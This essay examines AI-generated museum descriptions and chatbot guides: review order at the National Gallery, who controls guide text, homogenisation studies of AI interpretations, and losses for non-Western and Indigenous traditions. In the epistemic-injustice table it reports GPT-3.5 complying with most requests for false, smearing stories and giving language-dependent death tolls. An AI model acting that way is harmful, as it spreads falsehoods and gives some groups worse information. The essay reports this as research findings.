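The National Gallery of Art in Washington belonged to the same working group of American museums as Cleveland, according to Bobinac and Demarest (2026), who work at the two museums. In 2026 the gallery published automatic descriptions of more than 140,000 works. Fakewhale's *National Gallery of Art in Washington Uses AI to Automate Artwork Descriptions* reports that the gallery labels the descriptions as automatic, invites corrections and plans for staff to review them all, starting with the most-viewed images.

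This order is right if the aim is to spare as many people as possible from mistakes, but it also puts famous works first. The gallery hasn't announced a pace, but if, for illustration, its staff checked 50 descriptions a day, 250 days a year, they would finish the most popular 1,400 works, or 1%, in 28 working days and reach the last ones after about eleven years. A blind student writing about a famous painting could soon rely on its description, while one writing about an obscure printmaker might graduate before the staff checked the descriptions they needed.

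Fakewhale, a digital-art publication, adds that the order could reinforce itself. Teachers and researchers find it easier to use works with reliable descriptions, which brings those works more views and keeps them at the front of the queue. The delay matters even without this loop, which is plausible but probably weak, since people have many stronger reasons to look up a Vermeer than the quality of its description.

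The National Gallery of Art's *Institutional Backgrounder* (2025) describes the collection as covering the history of Western art. Almost everything in the queue is therefore Western, so the order can't do much to favour Western art over other art. Any disadvantage would fall on the less famous artists within that history, including many of the women whom Nochlin and Pollock wrote about.

One of them might be Mavis Pusey, a Jamaican-born abstract artist. The automatic description of her *Untitled (Abstract)* begins with black geometric shapes and white space, then compares them to a city skyline from an unusual angle or to puzzle pieces. Fakewhale objects that the description presents the comparison with the same certainty as the colours. Pusey took much of her imagery from New York's buildings and demolition sites, so the skyline may be a good reading, but the puzzle pieces look like a guess.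 A sighted visitor can check the description against the print, but a blind visitor has no independent way to tell which words report the picture and which interpret it.

Fakewhale proposes choosing works for review by several criteria, including the likelihood of error and the presence of lesser-known artists, plus a random sample. The random sample seems the most useful. Checking 400 random descriptions would take the imaginary staff eight days and give an estimate of the share with mistakes to within about five percentage points.

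### Who controls the text elsewhere

Some companies sell museums a guide and let them control its content. Artlas, which former Google engineer Grace Yao launched in 2025, has pilots at the Mori Art Museum in Tokyo, Dib Bangkok and the Institute of Contemporary Art Miami. *AI cultural companion Artlas expands pilots* (Ware, 2026) reports Yao's account that answers stay within approved museum content and verified sources, and that museums can edit and approve what visitors get. In front of Seurat's *La Grande Jatte*, a child might play a game of spotting details, an adult might hear about society at the time, and a specialist might learn how the pigments have changed. The topics vary, but all three visitors could be getting parts of a single interpretation.

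At the Hubei Provincial Museum in Wuhan, visitors point a phone at an object, such as the 2,500-year-old Sword of Goujian, and the chatbot Doubao explains it. ByteDance supplies the model, and the museum has made Doubao its official guide. *China's Hubei Provincial Museum launches official AI guide fluent in 12 dialects* (Chen, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, draws largely on the museum's press release, so its praise for the guide is weak evidence. The 12 dialects may well make local people feel more at home, but a visitor could still hear the same interpretation of the sword in Cantonese and in Wuhan dialect.

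The Metropolitan Museum in New York has kept much of its AI work experimental. A technologist spent six months there building more than 20 prototypes with Google's tools, including one for wall labels. Hollein and Sood (2026) report in *Explore The Met in new ways with generative AI* that curators collaborated closely on the prototypes. According to Google Arts & Culture's *Exploring GenAI on site at The Met*, visitors liked the ones that did something only AI could do, such as offering dozens of languages, and were sceptical of the others.

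*Turning cultural artifacts into interactive learning companions* (Salway, 2026) introduced Google's Talking Museum in September. It lets people chat with more than 190 objects on a website that no single museum runs. The Victoria and Albert Museum (V&A) in London went further in sharing its text when it began a trial in November 2025 that lets chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude look up its collection records directly (V&A, 2025). The museum controls the records, but the chatbot's developer and user control what the model does with them.

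Museum text can also end up in a guide that the museum never asked for. Museums + Heritage reported that Jonathan Talmi, an independent engineer, used the British Museum's online records to build The Living Museum, where visitors can talk to some 1.2 million objects. Talmi later summarised the angry response by saying that he had unwittingly "advanced a colonialist narrative", among other offences. Thomas, who quotes this, agrees with the critics but admires the engineering. The facts about the objects came from the museum, so if the narrative was colonialist, leaving the museum in control of the text might not have removed it.

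### What museum staff say

Wada (2026) interviewed eight people at three American museums for *Generative AI in Art Museum Interpretation*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington. The museums were the Dalí Museum in Florida, the MIT Museum and the Fine Arts Museums of San Francisco. A Dalí Museum staff member said that AI "doesn't drive our narratives, it supports them", and Wada found much the same attitude at all three museums.

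This is reassuring about accuracy but not about the risk of a single art history, because a tool that supports the museum's narrative also repeats it to more people, in more languages and at all hours. The Dalí Museum has a talking replica of the artist. Its developers trained it on his interviews, writings and recordings to reconstruct his public persona. Dalí invented much of that persona himself, so visitors who ask about his work get his own publicity as the default interpretation. The museum labels the answers as AI-generated and encourages visitors to take a guided tour as well.

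The staff were more worried about everyday reliability than about the canon. In San Francisco, they uploaded a rubric and a batch of exhibition texts for AI to review, and it applied the rubric too literally. They also used AI to shorten labels, then edited the results for made-up facts. An AI service for translation and speech cost the museum about $10 a month, but somebody still had to listen to the recordings and correct them, and it was unclear who would have time. A curator at the MIT Museum tried writing with AI once and gave up because the text didn't match the museum's curatorial voice.

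Interpretation could easily get lost when a label is shortened. If a curator's 150 words give an accepted reading and a doubt about it, and the limit is 100, the doubt is the obvious thing to cut, and human editors cut it too. Wada's study doesn't test whether shortening has this effect.

Eight people at museums that already use AI can't represent the whole profession. Greenberg surveyed 54 museum workers for *A Descriptive Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Usage and Opinions In Museums*. Of the 46 who gave an opinion of AI in museums, nine were positive, 17 negative and 20 mixed or unclear. The respondents volunteered through social media and a conference, and fewer than a third worked in art museums, so the sample isn't representative, but the results suggest that the people in charge of AI projects are keener than their colleagues. The public may be warier still. *AI can strengthen human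 connections to museums, report suggests* (Ontiveros Valdes, 2026) cites a survey of 2,045 American adults in which more than 70% opposed using AI in exhibitions. The same article reports that the National Gallery is exploring AI for art-historical interpretation, which would go well beyond describing what is visible.

### Whose account the museum's text is

A museum's collection database can contain records by many authors with different opinions. A cataloguer may have written one record in 1920 and a curator another last year, and a retrieval program can fetch either. London Museum warns that its older records contain offensive and outdated terms, which Clio may repeat. The museum instructs the model to use respectful language, but this changes the vocabulary more than the underlying judgement. If Gaganendranath Tagore's Cubism were described as derivative in a record, that judgement would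 remain after a polite rewording.

New museum writing can have the opposite effect. Thomas told Museums + Heritage that the AI on London Museum's website links a gold coin from Guinea to stories about the British Empire and colonisation. It can do this because the museum has written those stories. A general chatbot may have learned this sort of context but doesn't mention it unless asked, so here the museum's text makes the default explanation more critical.

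Governments also influence what museums write. In Shanxi, a Chinese province known for its ancient temples, the provincial culture and tourism department collected the official guide scripts of nearly 100 sites for Doubao, an AI guide. A news report on the launch, *豆包成为山西文旅官方AI讲解员 覆盖上百个热门景区* (钱, 2026), adds that the department helped to sort and label tens of thousands of pieces of data to make the explanations more standardised and closer to local history. The report gives no sign that officials removed or altered any interpretation, and a visitor to a Tang-dynasty temple may be better off with the site's own script than with a chatbot's guess. Still, nearly 100 sites that once had separate guides, each free to improvise, now share a system whose text passed through one government office.

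In the United States, the government has put pressure on museums openly. In March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Truth and Sanity to American History*, directing the vice-president to seek to remove "improper ideology" from the Smithsonian's museums. The order singled out an exhibition about race and American sculpture at the Smithsonian American Art Museum. In August 2025, the White House wrote to the Smithsonian to announce a review of eight of its museums, including the American Art Museum. The review would cover wall texts, websites and educational materials.

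Retrieval would make this kind of pressure more effective. If a museum rewrites a label under orders, the old version remains in printed catalogues and probably in the training data of models that learned from the web. A guide that answers only from the museum's current text, to avoid inventing facts, also excludes critics who could object to the change. It will switch to the new interpretation as soon as somebody updates the files, and visitors will have no reason to suspect that there was ever another.

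### When machine text becomes data

Museums can also use AI-generated descriptions for search. The Metropolitan Museum has generated them for its search engine, which covers 550,000 objects, and doesn't show them to visitors as finished text. Turgeon and Au (2026), of the museum, call them "raw search material". Someone who types "mythical beasts" or "eating food together", in any of dozens of languages, can now find works whose official records don't contain those words. About two-thirds of the people who visit the collection online have no particular artwork in mind, so this could help obscure objects more than any label.

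Mistakes in these descriptions also affect what people find. If the model describes a ritual vessel as a vase, the vessel will appear in searches for vases but not in searches for ritual objects. Visitors can report a wrong description when they read it, but they are unlikely to report a work left out of their search results, since they won't know it is missing.

Museum descriptions also spread beyond the museum when search engines index them, students copy them and other programs summarise them. Cleveland's data feed includes a field that identifies AI text, but a developer who downloads the descriptions can leave that field out, which makes a Gemini description look like something the museum wrote.

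The next generation of models may then learn from it. It is hard to know whether this has already happened. Cleveland's 68,000 descriptions total at most about 5 million words, a negligible amount of training text. But for an obscure print, the machine's description could be the only text there is. So a machine's mistake, or just its bland wording, would have the most influence on what later models say about the works that people have written least about. Readers could easily mistake a later model's agreement for confirmation.

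## How AI explanations affect the people who read them

A chatbot that gives every visitor the same interpretation of a painting narrows what they think about it only if they remember and accept that interpretation. The closest experiment on whether people do this used poems, so its results may not apply to pictures.

### The poem experiment

In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) had 400 people in the United States interpret three poems, by Linda Pastan, Marilyn Nelson and Langston Hughes. Participants first read each poem on their own. They then picked out a striking word or phrase, a line that revealed the poet's voice and an element of style, and explained in two or three sentences what each one contributed. During this second step, 141 people had no help, 115 saw an interpretation by GPT-4o, and 144 had three interpretations, one already displayed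 and two that they could open with buttons.

Two graders trained in English literature scored the answers, and the participants rated their own experience. These are the averages:

| | No AI | One interpretation | Three interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of interpretation (1 to 5) | 1.65 | 2.52 | 2.25 |
| Quality of writing (1 to 5) | 1.68 | 2.71 | 2.46 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 7) | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
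| Confidence (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Reading one AI interpretation of a poem improved both performance and enjoyment, while reading three improved only performance. Only people who had never taken a college humanities course enjoyed the poems more. Those who had taken one also wrote better answers with AI, but having three interpretations made them less confident.

In 42.1% of the poem readings where three interpretations were available, the participant looked only at the one on display. Some participants felt they were competing with the AI, and one called it "a threat that I had to do better than". The three interpretations discussed different features of a poem and weren't chosen to contradict each other, so these results don't show how people would react to conflicting interpretations of a painting.

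Readers said they hadn't used the AI in about half of the readings (54.8% of those with one interpretation and 47.0% of those with three). But people who said they hadn't used the single interpretation still scored 2.19 for their own interpretations, compared with 1.65 for people who weren't shown one. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the first group learned from it without noticing. It could also be that better readers were more likely to turn down the help.

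Zhi and colleagues also counted the words that each answer shared with the AI's text. When the AI offered one interpretation, 15.4% of answers were identical to it, and another 25.2% shared more than 57.1% of their words with it. For example, GPT-4o interpreted "dangerous banks" in Pastan's poem as a metaphor for the boundaries within a relationship. One participant reworded this slightly and got 4 for interpretation and 5 for writing. Another wrote about "every scruple" instead, saying that love sweeps away careful thinking, and got 2 for both. The graders may have been right that the second answer was less developed, but under this kind of scoring, participants get no credit for adding a different reading.

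The people who copied word for word enjoyed the poems least, at 4.96 on average, compared with 6.12 for those who borrowed little. Copying may have reduced their enjoyment, or bored people may have copied to finish sooner.

The study compared each answer only with the AI's text, so it did not measure how similar readers' answers were to each other. The copying figures allow a rough estimate. Two randomly chosen readers of the same poem would both have copied the single interpretation word for word only about 2% of the time (0.154 × 0.154), and both would have copied it or borrowed heavily from it about 16% of the time. These estimates leave out readers who restated the idea in their own words. The data are public, so researchers could sort the answers by what they claim about each poem and check whether the groups with AI agree more.

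The experiment also suggests that an explanation can take attention away from the work. People without AI kept their cursor over the poem for 13.5% of the time, compared with 9.9% for people with one AI interpretation. Cursor position is only a rough measure of attention, but many gallery visitors will recognise reading about a painting instead of looking at it.

### Chatbots and people looking at art

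The studies with actual artworks are smaller or address different questions. For *ArtBot* (2025), von Davier, Larsen and colleagues built a chatbot that asks people questions to make them think about a painting. They tested it on 13 people, mostly graduate students, with nine Western paintings from the Ashmolean Museum. Each person saw three paintings with only a short label, three with a wall text by a curator or art historian, and three with ArtBot, then rated their understanding of each painting and wrote an explanation.

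People wrote explanations at a higher school-grade level after using ArtBot or reading the wall text than after seeing the label alone, with no clear difference between ArtBot and the wall text. But these grade levels come from formulas that count features such as long words, so a person can raise the level by borrowing a curator's vocabulary. An experienced teacher on the research team also graded the explanations, without knowing which condition each came from, and found no significant difference among the three conditions.

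The test had 13 participants, so it could have missed a noticeable difference in quality between ArtBot and a wall text. ArtBot also had the museum's wall texts in its database, so the two conditions shared some material. As with the poems, the researchers didn't check whether people ended up with the same interpretation.

Visitors may want facts from a chatbot more than interpretation. In *Exploring Artists' and Art Viewers' Perspectives for Art Chatbots* (2025), Liu, Law and Shum asked 102 visitors at four Chinese galleries to write questions about paintings, addressed to either an artist or a chatbot. About 43% of the questions for the artist concerned meaning, emotion or the artist's outlook, compared with 25% of those for the chatbot.

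Nobody answered those questions, but the same researchers later put a working chatbot in four galleries. In *ArtiQ* (Liu, Law and Shum, 2026), 51 visitors asked it 420 questions about Chinese ink paintings. They rated its answers to factual questions 4.30 out of 5 for helpfulness and its answers to interpretive ones 3.40. The app marked the interpretive answers "for reference only", with a note that the artist would revise them, which probably lowered the ratings. Twelve visitors later compared 59 of the revised answers with the chatbot's drafts and found 39 better, 18 about the same and two less helpful. One visitor preferred a longer chatbot draft because it gave them more to think about.

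So these visitors probably didn't accept the chatbot's interpretations as final. But they had a living artist to compare the chatbot with, which isn't possible for a Ming landscape. People can also get an interpretation they didn't ask for, such as a paragraph on what a picture means when they asked only who painted it.

### How everyone can gain while variety falls

The best-known experiments on whether AI makes people's work more similar tested creative writing and brainstorming, using models that are now several generations old. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some could get one story idea from GPT-4, some could get up to five, and the rest had no AI. Other people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered AI. Access to up to five ideas raised ratings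 for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness (roughly, whether the story could become a published book) by 9.0%. Ratings rose most for the least creative writers.

The stories by people with AI access were also more alike. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea moved a story 0.87 points closer to the average of its group. That is about 11% of the range of scores among stories written without AI, which was only 8.1 points.

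*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) compared ChatGPT with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic advice such as "Turn it upside down". The 33 participants did tasks such as suggesting improvements to a toy or imagining what would happen if gravity became very weak. Each person's own ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with the cards, but different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT. Ideas were an average distance of 0.24 from the group's typical idea with ChatGPT and 0.28 with the cards. This is weak evidence on its own because the sample was small and the number of ideas that only one person had did not clearly differ between ChatGPT and the cards.

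An invented example shows how an AI explanation can improve people's readings of an artwork while making them less varied. Suppose 100 visitors look at a Namatjira watercolour without help and arrive at five different readings, each held by 20 visitors. All five are plausible but poorly supported, and a specialist would give each visitor 2 out of 5. A chatbot then offers a well-supported version of one of the five, which would score 3. If all 100 visitors adopt it, each gains a point, including the 20 who already held that reading and now support it better. The average rises from 2 to 3, and the other four readings disappear.

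For partial use, we can measure variety as the chance that two randomly picked visitors hold different readings. A formula from Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, gives this chance:

**variety = (1 − x)² × A + x² × G + 2x(1 − x) × B**

- x is the share of visitors who use the chatbot.
- A is the chance that two visitors without the chatbot differ.
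- G is the chance that two visitors with the chatbot differ.
- B is the chance that a visitor with it and a visitor without it differ.

The formula adds up the possible kinds of pairs, weighted by their probabilities. Neither visitor uses the chatbot with probability (1 − x)², both use it with probability x², and exactly one uses it with probability 2x(1 − x). Here A is 0.8, G is 0 and B is 0.8. If half the visitors use the chatbot, variety is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

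The result depends heavily on what people would have thought without help. Suppose instead that all 100 visitors would have seen only "a nice view", which the specialist also gives 2, and the chatbot's reading is new to them. Then A is 0 and B is 1:

| Share using the chatbot | Average score | Variety, starting from five readings | Variety, starting from one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
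| Half | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| All | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, moderate use of the chatbot creates disagreement, and heavier use then reduces it. Gallery visitors with little background in art may well be closer to this case than to the one in the first column. If so, moderate use of a chatbot would make their views more varied.

### What later studies found

Later work mostly supports the early results but shows that the loss of variety isn't inevitable. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI produced somewhat more creative work, by 0.27 on a scale much like Cohen's d. The variety of their ideas fell by 0.86 on the same scale, but that estimate is based on only six results. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a comparison in which human essays added about two to eight times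 as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's did. That comparison applies most directly to people who hand in the AI's text unchanged.

How much AI reduces the variety of people's ideas depends heavily on who does which part of the work. Nguyen and colleagues collected short stories and scientific hypotheses from people who used AI in different ways. In one task, people had to suggest why stars were vanishing from the sky one by one. One person proposed that the world is an illusion whose artist is erasing them, and another blamed aliens, while all three AI answers printed as examples involved dark matter. Variety fell most when the researchers simulated people copying the AI's answer, but it also fell when people wrote their own draft and the AI finished it. So a student who works out a reading of a painting alone and asks a chatbot only to polish it might still end up with a reading closer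 to everyone else's.

When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the text, the hypotheses were more varied than those written without AI, and the stories were only slightly less varied. Using five models and a range of personas instead of one model also increased variety in most cases. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), which extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment, had already found that people given plot ideas from ten different AI personas wrote stories about as varied as those written without AI. Much of the loss of variety in the original experiment may therefore have come from giving everyone the same kind of suggestion.

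All of these tasks rewarded invention, and an account of a painting can be wrong in a way that a story about a stamp and a letter can't. If a chatbot corrects visitors who take Delacroix's Medea for a loving mother, their interpretations vary less, but they lose nothing worth keeping.

### One model and one textbook

Long before chatbots existed, Gombrich's *The Story of Art* gave a huge readership one account of art, and audio guides play the same words to every listener. None of these experiments included a textbook or an audio guide. The closest comparison is the wall text in the ArtBot study, which did about as well as the chatbot, so there is no good evidence that one model makes people think more alike than one book did.

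Anderson and colleagues' results with the cards suggest one relevant difference. Everyone used the same deck, yet people's ideas were less alike with it than with ChatGPT. The researchers attribute this to the cryptic cards leaving the user a lot to work out, while ChatGPT's answers already look finished. A textbook chapter on landscape painting is somewhere in between, because a student still has to apply it to the watercolour in front of them. A chatbot explains that particular watercolour, in sentences the student can put straight into an essay. An audio guide also gives a finished interpretation, so in this respect it is closer to the chatbot than to the textbook.

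Chatbots also explain far more works than survey books or audio guides do. A survey book covers a small fraction of the world's art, and an audio guide usually covers a museum's highlights. For everything else, visitors had at most a label and had to interpret the work themselves. A chatbot will interpret an obscure print as readily as the *Mona Lisa*. This could help someone who would otherwise have walked past the print, but it also gives a default interpretation to works that never had one.

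Sameness is also harder to notice in chatbot answers than in a textbook. Students who have all read the same chapter know that they have, and so does their teacher, who can dispute the chapter in class. Critics could open Janson's first edition and see who was missing. Chatbot users get their answers privately and in different words. Anderson and colleagues point out that people can see when their own ideas repeat but can't easily compare them with other people's. A teacher with thirty differently worded essays might not realise that most of them repeat a chatbot's argument.

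Unlike an audio guide, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions. The visitors in the ArtiQ study asked about eight questions each, and people who pursue different questions could come away with more varied ideas than people who all heard the same recording. How often this happens depends on what they type, since visitors who stop after "What does this painting mean?" are using the chatbot much like an audio guide. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, 86% of participants pasted the task into ChatGPT exactly as they had received it, although most of them then asked for something more specific or different.

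## What minority and non-Western traditions stand to lose

Repeating the most common account of an artwork harms some traditions more than others. A student who copies a chatbot's reading of *The Starry Night* can find many other readings in a library. For a Yoruba door or a Native American song, there may be only a few published accounts, all by outsiders, and the people who know better may not want to publish. More text would help with most of the losses below but make one of them worse.

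### Omission

Janke (2026), in *Wikimedia and GLAMs*, gives an example of how knowledge goes missing before any model is trained. Suppose a Wikipedia editor wants to write about an Indigenous object in a museum. Wikipedia requires published sources, but the elders who know the object pass on their knowledge by word of mouth. The editor therefore relies on an ethnographic book from the 1940s, whose author never consulted the community and may have got the object's name or purpose wrong. By following the rules, the editor adds the book's account to an encyclopedia on which language models train.

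Artists within the European tradition can disappear from art history too. Judith Leyster was a successful painter in seventeenth-century Haarlem, but later dealers and collectors mistook her paintings for Frans Hals's. Cornelis Hofstede de Groot rediscovered her only in 1893, when he recognised her monogram on a supposed Hals. Older books on Hals may therefore praise her work as his, and these books are easy to digitise and train on because they are out of copyright.

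The harm of omission in art is mostly inferred from this kind of history. The closest evidence from AI output is the small model that defaulted to t-shirts when it had learned no local clothing.

Another test examined gender bias in how women are depicted, not in how women artists are treated. In *Bias Detection in Cultural Heritage Metadata*, Oddi, Romagna and colleagues gave GPT-4o 50 pictures from the Italian culture ministry's catalogue, found with keywords such as "woman", "slave" and "servant". GPT-4o's description of one picture, a ski resort poster, mentioned a skiing family with a woman and child in front. When GPT-4o was asked whether the picture showed gender or ethnic bias, its answer was that the mother guides the child while the father follows at a distance.

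GPT-4o found gender bias in all 50 pictures and ethnic bias in only eight. The researchers had looked for likely cases and noted that ethnic bias was rarer in the catalogue, but they still conclude that the model tends to miss subtle ethnic stereotypes. The poster fits the suspicion that models can produce such criticism but leave it out by default, though few people would expect social criticism when they ask for a description. Because GPT-4o found gender bias in every picture, its answers are also little help in judging any particular one.

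### How rasa becomes "emotion"

Rasa literally means juice or taste. In the *Natyashastra*, an ancient Sanskrit treatise on drama, rasa is what an audience savours when a performance succeeds. The treatise says that it comes from combining the causes of an emotion, its visible effects, and the passing moods that go with it. Later critics applied the idea to poetry and painting.

In a court painting of a woman waiting at night for her lover, the causes of the emotion include the empty bed and the storm clouds, its effects include her drooping posture, and the passing moods are worry and hope. If these work together, a prepared viewer tastes *shringara*, the rasa of love, here in the form felt when lovers are apart. The Kashmiri philosopher Abhinavagupta, who wrote about a thousand years ago, held that this differs from ordinary longing because it no longer belongs to anyone in particular.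 That helps explain why people can enjoy a tragedy.

A chatbot might write that the painting "conveys a deep emotion of longing". This is true of the woman, but it doesn't distinguish what she feels from the rasa that the viewer tastes. "Expression" is worse, because it suggests that the painter was longing for somebody. Both words also leave out rasa's use as a standard of judgement. A critic who uses rasa can say that the painting fails because the clouds and the posture work against each other, whereas "emotion" gives no reason to look at how they combine.

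The way people usually look at art in museums probably encourages this kind of translation. Hullman and colleagues argue that by housing works from many cultures together, museums present them as sharing a truth about being human. It is easy to write "Longing is universal" about almost any picture of someone alone.

AI-generated pictures show some evidence of a similar flattening. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) discusses images that people made with Midjourney of imagined group selfies from the past. Native Americans and Japanese warriors beam at the camera like modern Americans, and Aztec warriors smile alongside Spanish conquistadors. But this is one blogger's observation about an image generator from 2023, and the harm to rasa is an inference.

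A reader who knows no Sanskrit needs the translation "emotion" as a starting point, but the loss occurs when the explanation stops there. Keeping the Sanskrit word wouldn't be enough to prevent this, as the empty use of "artistic conception" in the critique of Shen Zhou showed.

### Makers without names

The Yoruba sculptor Olowe of Ise carved a door for the palace at Ikere, in what is now Nigeria, in the early 1910s. It shows the king receiving a British official, who arrives in a litter. The British Museum acquired it in 1924.

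Older labels for African sculpture often gave only a people and a material, such as "Yoruba, wood", which is like labelling Michelangelo's *David* "Florentine, marble". If a door by the Yoruba sculptor Olowe is labelled this way, a reader can explain it only by what Yoruba people in general believed or did. A reader who knows that Olowe carved it can compare it with his other carvings, ask who commissioned it and notice what he did differently from other Yoruba sculptors.

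Some makers' names really are lost. The Indianapolis Museum of Art at Newfields has a Native American birdstone, at least 1,500 years old, whose maker it lists as "Unknown". Anderson, Hudson and colleagues (2026) report in *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data* that the museum has added a notice that the attribution is incomplete. Readers of the notice at least learn that something is missing, which they might not learn from a chatbot's confident paragraph on "the birdstone tradition".

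In other cases the name is in an archive and nobody has looked for it. *Social Inclusion in Curated Contexts* (Huang and Liem, 2022) gives the example of a portrait by Simon Maris in the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. The museum described the sitter in 1922 as an "East Indian type", and in the 1970s a curator titled the picture "Little Negress". After a public debate in 2015, the museum changed the title to "Young Woman with a Fan". In 2020, research in the Maris family's papers revealed that her name was Isabella and she was 12 when she posed.

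Isabella was a sitter rather than an artist, but the problem is much the same. No model could have worked out her name from the picture, and the training data probably still includes copies of the older titles.

The evidence here comes from museum history. AI tests could hide the problem, because a model that answers "unknown" may get full marks for repeating a gap in museum records.

### A living practice in the past tense

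In March 1890, the amateur anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes recorded songs and stories of the Passamaquoddy, a Native American people in Maine, on wax cylinders. The cylinders are among the earliest known sound recordings in the United States. They eventually went to the Library of Congress, whose catalogue listed them as the "Fewkes recordings" and named Harvard University as the rights holder. Nothing in the record made it clear that the narratives, their language and the land they came from were Passamaquoddy.

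A guide that worked from that record would explain an early experiment by a collector. It might add that the Passamaquoddy "used" such songs in ceremonies, wrongly implying that the people no longer exist. From 2015 the library worked with the tribal historian Donald Soctomah, and Passamaquoddy elders listened to restored versions and identified songs and names. Anderson, Hudson and colleagues report that this helped the community start reviving parts of its culture. The songs also gave the elders a way to reconnect with their ancestors.

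Even the word "object" can place something in the past. The Smithsonian's National Museum of the American Indian has put special-care notices on 50,000 items it can't yet return, and the guidance calls these "belongings and relatives". A chatbot that explains one of them as an artefact repeats the museum's older view of it.

It is again an inference that models describe some living traditions in the past tense more often than others, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could show a model a hundred objects of kinds that people still make and use, half of them European, such as Murano glass and church vestments, and half from elsewhere. They could then compare how often the model's answers use the past tense for each half.

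### Knowledge that was never public

In 1976, Pitjantjatjara men asked a court in Australia's Northern Territory to stop the sale of *Nomads of the Australian Desert*, by the anthropologist Charles Mountford. Decades earlier, men had told him in confidence about sacred places and ceremonies, and the plaintiffs feared the damage if women, children and uninitiated men saw the book. The court agreed to stop the sale in the Territory. The plaintiffs did not have to show that Mountford had made a mistake, since a more accurate book would have revealed more of what he was told in confidence.

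Similar rules apply to some Aboriginal art. When men at Papunya, in central Australia, began painting for sale in the early 1970s, some of their pictures included ceremonial designs or objects that other Aboriginal people objected to seeing in public. Painters later left out or disguised many of these.

A chatbot could easily disclose such knowledge if its training data included a book like Mountford's, or a paraphrase of it, and a user uploaded a photograph of a painting and asked what the circles mean. Cleveland's rule of describing only what is visible would not prevent this if the design itself is restricted, because even a careful 75-word description would disclose it.

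This harm is also inferred, though there is evidence about what companies collect. In *Verbal Submission*, Brown told a United Nations special rapporteur in 2026 that Meta had taken more than 37 titles from Magabala Books, an Aboriginal publisher, to train its AI. One was *Yorro Yorro*, a book of great cultural importance from the Kimberley region. Magabala had published these books for anyone to read, and it objects that Meta neither asked nor paid. But a company that collects books without asking has no obvious way to tell which ones are restricted.

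### Does "epistemic injustice" describe these losses?

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" in 2007 for wrongs done to people as knowers. She distinguishes two types, the first of which is testimonial injustice, or giving people's word too little credit because of prejudice against their identity. Kay and colleagues use the example of Flint, Michigan, where officials dismissed residents' complaints about foul tap water until researchers found lead in it. The second type, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when a society lacks the concepts that people need to understand their own experience or explain it to others. For example, transgender people have often had to describe their lives to listeners who lacked the concepts to understand them.

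Kay and colleagues extend this to generative AI, with four kinds:

| Kind | What happens | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified testimonial injustice | A model spreads prejudiced accounts from its training data | GPT-3.5 went along with 80 of 100 requests for false stories, including one that smeared the parents of murdered children |
| Manipulative testimonial injustice | People use a model to discredit a group | Users of the forum 4chan made racist propaganda with an image generator |
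| Hermeneutical ignorance | A model lacks the ideas needed to understand a group's experience | The smiling Aztecs |
| Hermeneutical access injustice | People get worse information because of who they are or what language they use | GPT-3.5 gave lower death tolls for an airstrike on Kurdish targets in Turkish than in Kurdish |

Gaganendranath Tagore's case fits Kay and colleagues' concept of amplified testimonial injustice fairly well. If a model repeats Archer's verdict on Tagore's Cubism, it spreads one critic's prejudice to people who have never heard of Archer. The concept also requires readers to trust the model more than they should. That isn't certain, since the gallery visitors who used ArtiQ trusted its facts more than its interpretations.

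Janke's example fits less well. Wikipedia requires published sources from everyone, and the editor may greatly respect the elders. The rule has unequal effects because collectors could get published and elders mostly couldn't. I think most people would call this an injustice if they knew the history, but it can happen without anyone disbelieving the elders.

Indian critics have had a rich vocabulary for rasa for well over a thousand years, so leaving it out doesn't fit Fricker's original idea of hermeneutical injustice. Only the listener lacks the concept. "Hermeneutical ignorance" comes closer, though a large model has probably learned what rasa is and could explain it if asked. It fails to use the idea when someone shows it a painting.

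Leyster and Olowe lost credit for their work, which is different from being disbelieved. A philosopher could argue that a sculptor is a kind of knower, but "unfair credit" describes the wrong more simply. The Passamaquoddy case fits Fricker's account more easily, because she also discusses people whom nobody bothers to ask.

The theory is weakest on restricted knowledge. The Pitjantjatjara men complained that the wrong people would learn something true. Worse, Kay and colleagues define access injustice partly as withholding information because of someone's identity, and a rule that only initiated men may see a design does exactly that. They do recommend that groups control data about themselves, which suggests that whether withholding information is unjust depends on who decides to withhold it. But none of their four kinds of injustice takes into account who has that authority.

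### CARE and the Traditional Knowledge labels

Indigenous researchers have worked out such principles in detail. Scientists who share data often follow the FAIR principles, which say that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (usable across different systems) and reusable. FAIR doesn't ask whom the data are about. At a workshop in Botswana in 2018, Indigenous researchers and their allies drafted a complement called CARE, which Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, explain:

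- **Collective benefit:** the use of the data should benefit the people they come from.
- **Authority to control:** those people decide how others may use the data, even when a museum or government holds them.
- **Responsibility:** whoever works with the data should build respectful relationships with the community and help it to use the data itself.
- **Ethics:** the community judges what counts as a harm or a benefit, including in future uses.

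"Data" here includes stories, cultural sites and belongings, so a museum's notes on a ceremonial shield would count. *IKTRACE* (2026) argues that following CARE matters even more with AI, which can produce inaccurate or harmful accounts of Indigenous knowledge.

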